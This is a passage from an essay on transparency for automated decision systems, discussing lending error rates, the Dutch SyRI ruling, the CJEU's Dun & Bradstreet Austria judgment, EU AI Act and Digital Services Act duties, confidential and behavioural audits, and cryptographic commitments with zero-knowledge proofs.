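Frequent retraining is harder to deal with. A lender that retrains monthly may need a year to find out who defaults, and by then it has replaced its model twelve times. Monthly samples may also be too small to reveal a change. If 300 good borrowers from Group B apply each month and the lender wrongly refuses 10% of them, chance alone will move the monthly figure between about 7% and 13%, so a real rise to 12% could easily go unnoticed. Pooling the year's 3,600 cases narrows the margin to about one percentage point, but the result is an average over twelve models.

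The lender can get a faster answer by testing each new model on a fixed set of past applicants whose outcomes it knows. This gives every version an error profile before it makes any decisions. The fixed set can't reveal new kinds of gaming or changes in the economy, so the lender would also need the slower yearly figures. Together, the two measurements would work reasonably well for monthly retraining. For a system like ByteDance's Monolith, which changes every minute, an error profile would only make sense for a period, such as a week, rather than a single version.

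A lender also doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, unless it accepts a small random sample of them, which would lead to some extra defaults. Without such a sample, it can only estimate the first row of the table. Cofone and Strandburg accept that error rates are sometimes unknown, and suggest publishing how many people in each group got a good result instead. They consider it a warning sign if an operator hasn't calculated its error rates at all.

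The figures would usually come from the operator, which could choose flattering test data. An auditor should therefore be able to repeat the calculation.

### The Dutch fraud detector

Cofone and Strandburg want courts to examine claims of secrecy critically. The Hague District Court (2020) did so in a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could use up to 17 categories of data. The system gave people points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged anyone whose total was above a cut-off. After a human check, officials could file a "risk report" and keep it for up to two years without telling the person.

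The government refused to reveal SyRI's warning signs or model, even to the court, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree, denied that it was self-learning, and did not claim that it was too complex to explain. The judges said they couldn't check this description because the government had given them nothing to check it with. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it to do so and to adjust its model based on results.

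The court struck down the rules governing SyRI for violating the right to private life. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it. No one could check whether SyRI discriminated against poor people or immigrants either, which the court considered a real risk because the system used risk profiles and could draw on so much data. The court also objected to the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project. But it rejected some of the campaigners' arguments, agreeing that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves.

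Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court in the SyRI case was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. That goes a little beyond the judgment, because the judges did not decide how easily people could have gamed SyRI. They held that the law needed either some insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. The court might have upheld a law that let independent experts examine the model in confidence.

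The government also kept secret more than its own argument required. It said it had validated the model and the warning signs, but it gave the court no evidence. Publishing how often flagged people turned out to be innocent would not have helped anyone commit fraud. The government had also already given public examples of warning signs, such as a rapid rise in a benefit claimant's bank balance, so it evidently thought people could safely know some of them.

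### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European ruling on explanations of automated decisions concerned a woman known in the case as CK. A mobile operator in Austria refused her a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

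In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had to tell CK more or justify not doing so. The company added nothing, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what the company should provide, including her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges that led to each value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

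The Austrian judges asked for guidance on EU data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this phrase gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

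This is a sensible answer to the argument from complexity, since the court did not ask for full transparency. A company that keeps the version of the model that made a decision can rerun it with altered data and describe how the result changes, even if nobody can interpret the parameters.

Such an explanation could help someone game the system, but how much it would help depends on the data. The expert's examples included date of birth, sex and address, and CK could change only the address without lying.

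Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was trade secrecy, which Austrian law generally accepted as a reason to refuse access. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state may not exclude access as a rule in such cases. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

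The ruling does less to help people check what they are told. CK had good reason to doubt the company, since it had sent her an excellent score but she was denied the contract because of its assessment. The court said the company must explain that difference, but did not give her the formula or the list of other people's scores, so she may still need an official to confirm that the explanation is true. The process was also slow. The European ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court decided in her favour.

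### Other duties under EU law

The right in CK's case covers fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This helps with the problem of many hands, because the company that calculates the score then owes an explanation and can't simply refer people to the lender.

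Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a broader right, which covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output as well as automated ones. Someone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not financial fraud detection. A lender would therefore have to explain its credit model's role in a refusal, while the vendor's fraud filter might fall outside the right.

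It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies to credit assessment. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules are those in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, the right is therefore already in force. But the article that defines high-risk systems was also postponed, so a lender could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until a court or the legislature settles this, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the data protection right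 that CK used.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, imposes duties on online platforms, including some that concern algorithms. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

- Platforms other than small companies must describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why.
- A platform that removes or demotes a post must usually tell the author why, and whether it used automation. It owes no reasons for deceptive bulk advertising.
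- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- These large platforms must also explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to regulators on request.
- Since 29 October 2025, researchers whom a regulator has vetted can apply for these platforms' internal data to study such risks.

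None of this requires a platform to publish its code or exact signal weights, so X's August release went beyond its legal duty in that respect. The exception for bulk advertising is a good response to gaming because it withholds explanations from the people most likely to abuse them. Everyone else still gets a reason, though X's label tool provides only part of one.

### Confidential access

Regulators and vetted researchers can see information withheld from the public, on condition that they keep it confidential. Courts can similarly restrict a document to the judge, or to the other side's lawyers and experts. Confidential access mainly addresses the objection that disclosure would let people game the system. For example, a tax authority can show an auditor its whole model without showing it to tax evaders.

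Disclosure to selected audiences does less to address complexity. An expert with full access to a huge neural network may still be unable to explain it, but can run tests that an outsider can't. A regulator with access can also examine a modular system as a whole if it can demand records from every company involved.

Whether disclosure to a selected audience works depends on who gets access. Colombia gave its secret formula to officials who could alter the records, and they abused it. An auditor cannot alter the records but may depend on the operator for future work. Cofone and Strandburg note that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem, so it matters who pays the auditor.

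The operator can also obstruct access. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may object to a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets or create serious security risks, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. The act also requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to provide this access.

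### Tests of behaviour

An auditor can also study a system's behavior without examining its internals. The auditor could send the lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or compare the feeds that a social network shows to volunteers. The argument from complexity does not apply to such tests, because nobody has to interpret the parameters and a test of the whole system covers every component at once.

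They also leave the rule secret, at least at first. Someone who can submit unlimited applications can gradually work the rule out, so a lender that fears gaming should give this kind of access to auditors and not to everyone.

Tests can cover only a small share of the possible inputs, and an operator might treat an auditor's queries differently from real ones. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An auditor therefore needs some assurance that the system being tested is the one making the real decisions.

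### Proof that the operator used a fixed rule

The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed can provide that assurance. The lender feeds its rule m and a long random number r into a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the result:

c = H(m, r)

If the lender later changes even one weight, the string will no longer match, and finding a different rule that produces the same string is practically impossible. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, someone who knew that the lender used a scorecard with four items, each worth 0 to 10 points, could hash all 14,641 possible sets of points and see which one matched.

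The lender could reveal m and r to a court to prove that it had kept to its rule. To keep the rule secret from the court as well, it needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers your friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

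With a loan, the procedure would go like this.

1. The lender publishes c before it accepts any applications.
2. It sends each applicant a decision, together with a proof that the rule behind c produces this decision from the applicant's data.
3. The applicant's computer checks the proof, without learning the rule.

If the published c is the same for everyone, applicants know that the lender judged them all by one rule. The lender can also prove facts about the rule, for example that it ignores the applicant's sex.

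This method answers the arguments from gaming and trade secrecy because the rule stays hidden. It also partly addresses the concern that models change, since a lender that retrains every month can publish a new string for each version and tie every decision to one of them. The proof does not make an incomprehensible rule easier to understand. It also does not show that the rule is good or that the data are true, so a corrupt official who enters false answers will get a valid proof of the wrong score. For large neural networks, producing the proof takes far more computing than making the decision, so the method is currently more practical for a scorecard than for a model like X's Phoenix.

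A proof would have been useful in CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet told her that her credit was very good, but its assessment led the phone company to refuse her. If Dun & Bradstreet had been required to prove that both results came from the same committed rule and the same data, it would have had to account for the mismatch at once. She would still have needed the explanation that the court later said she was owed.
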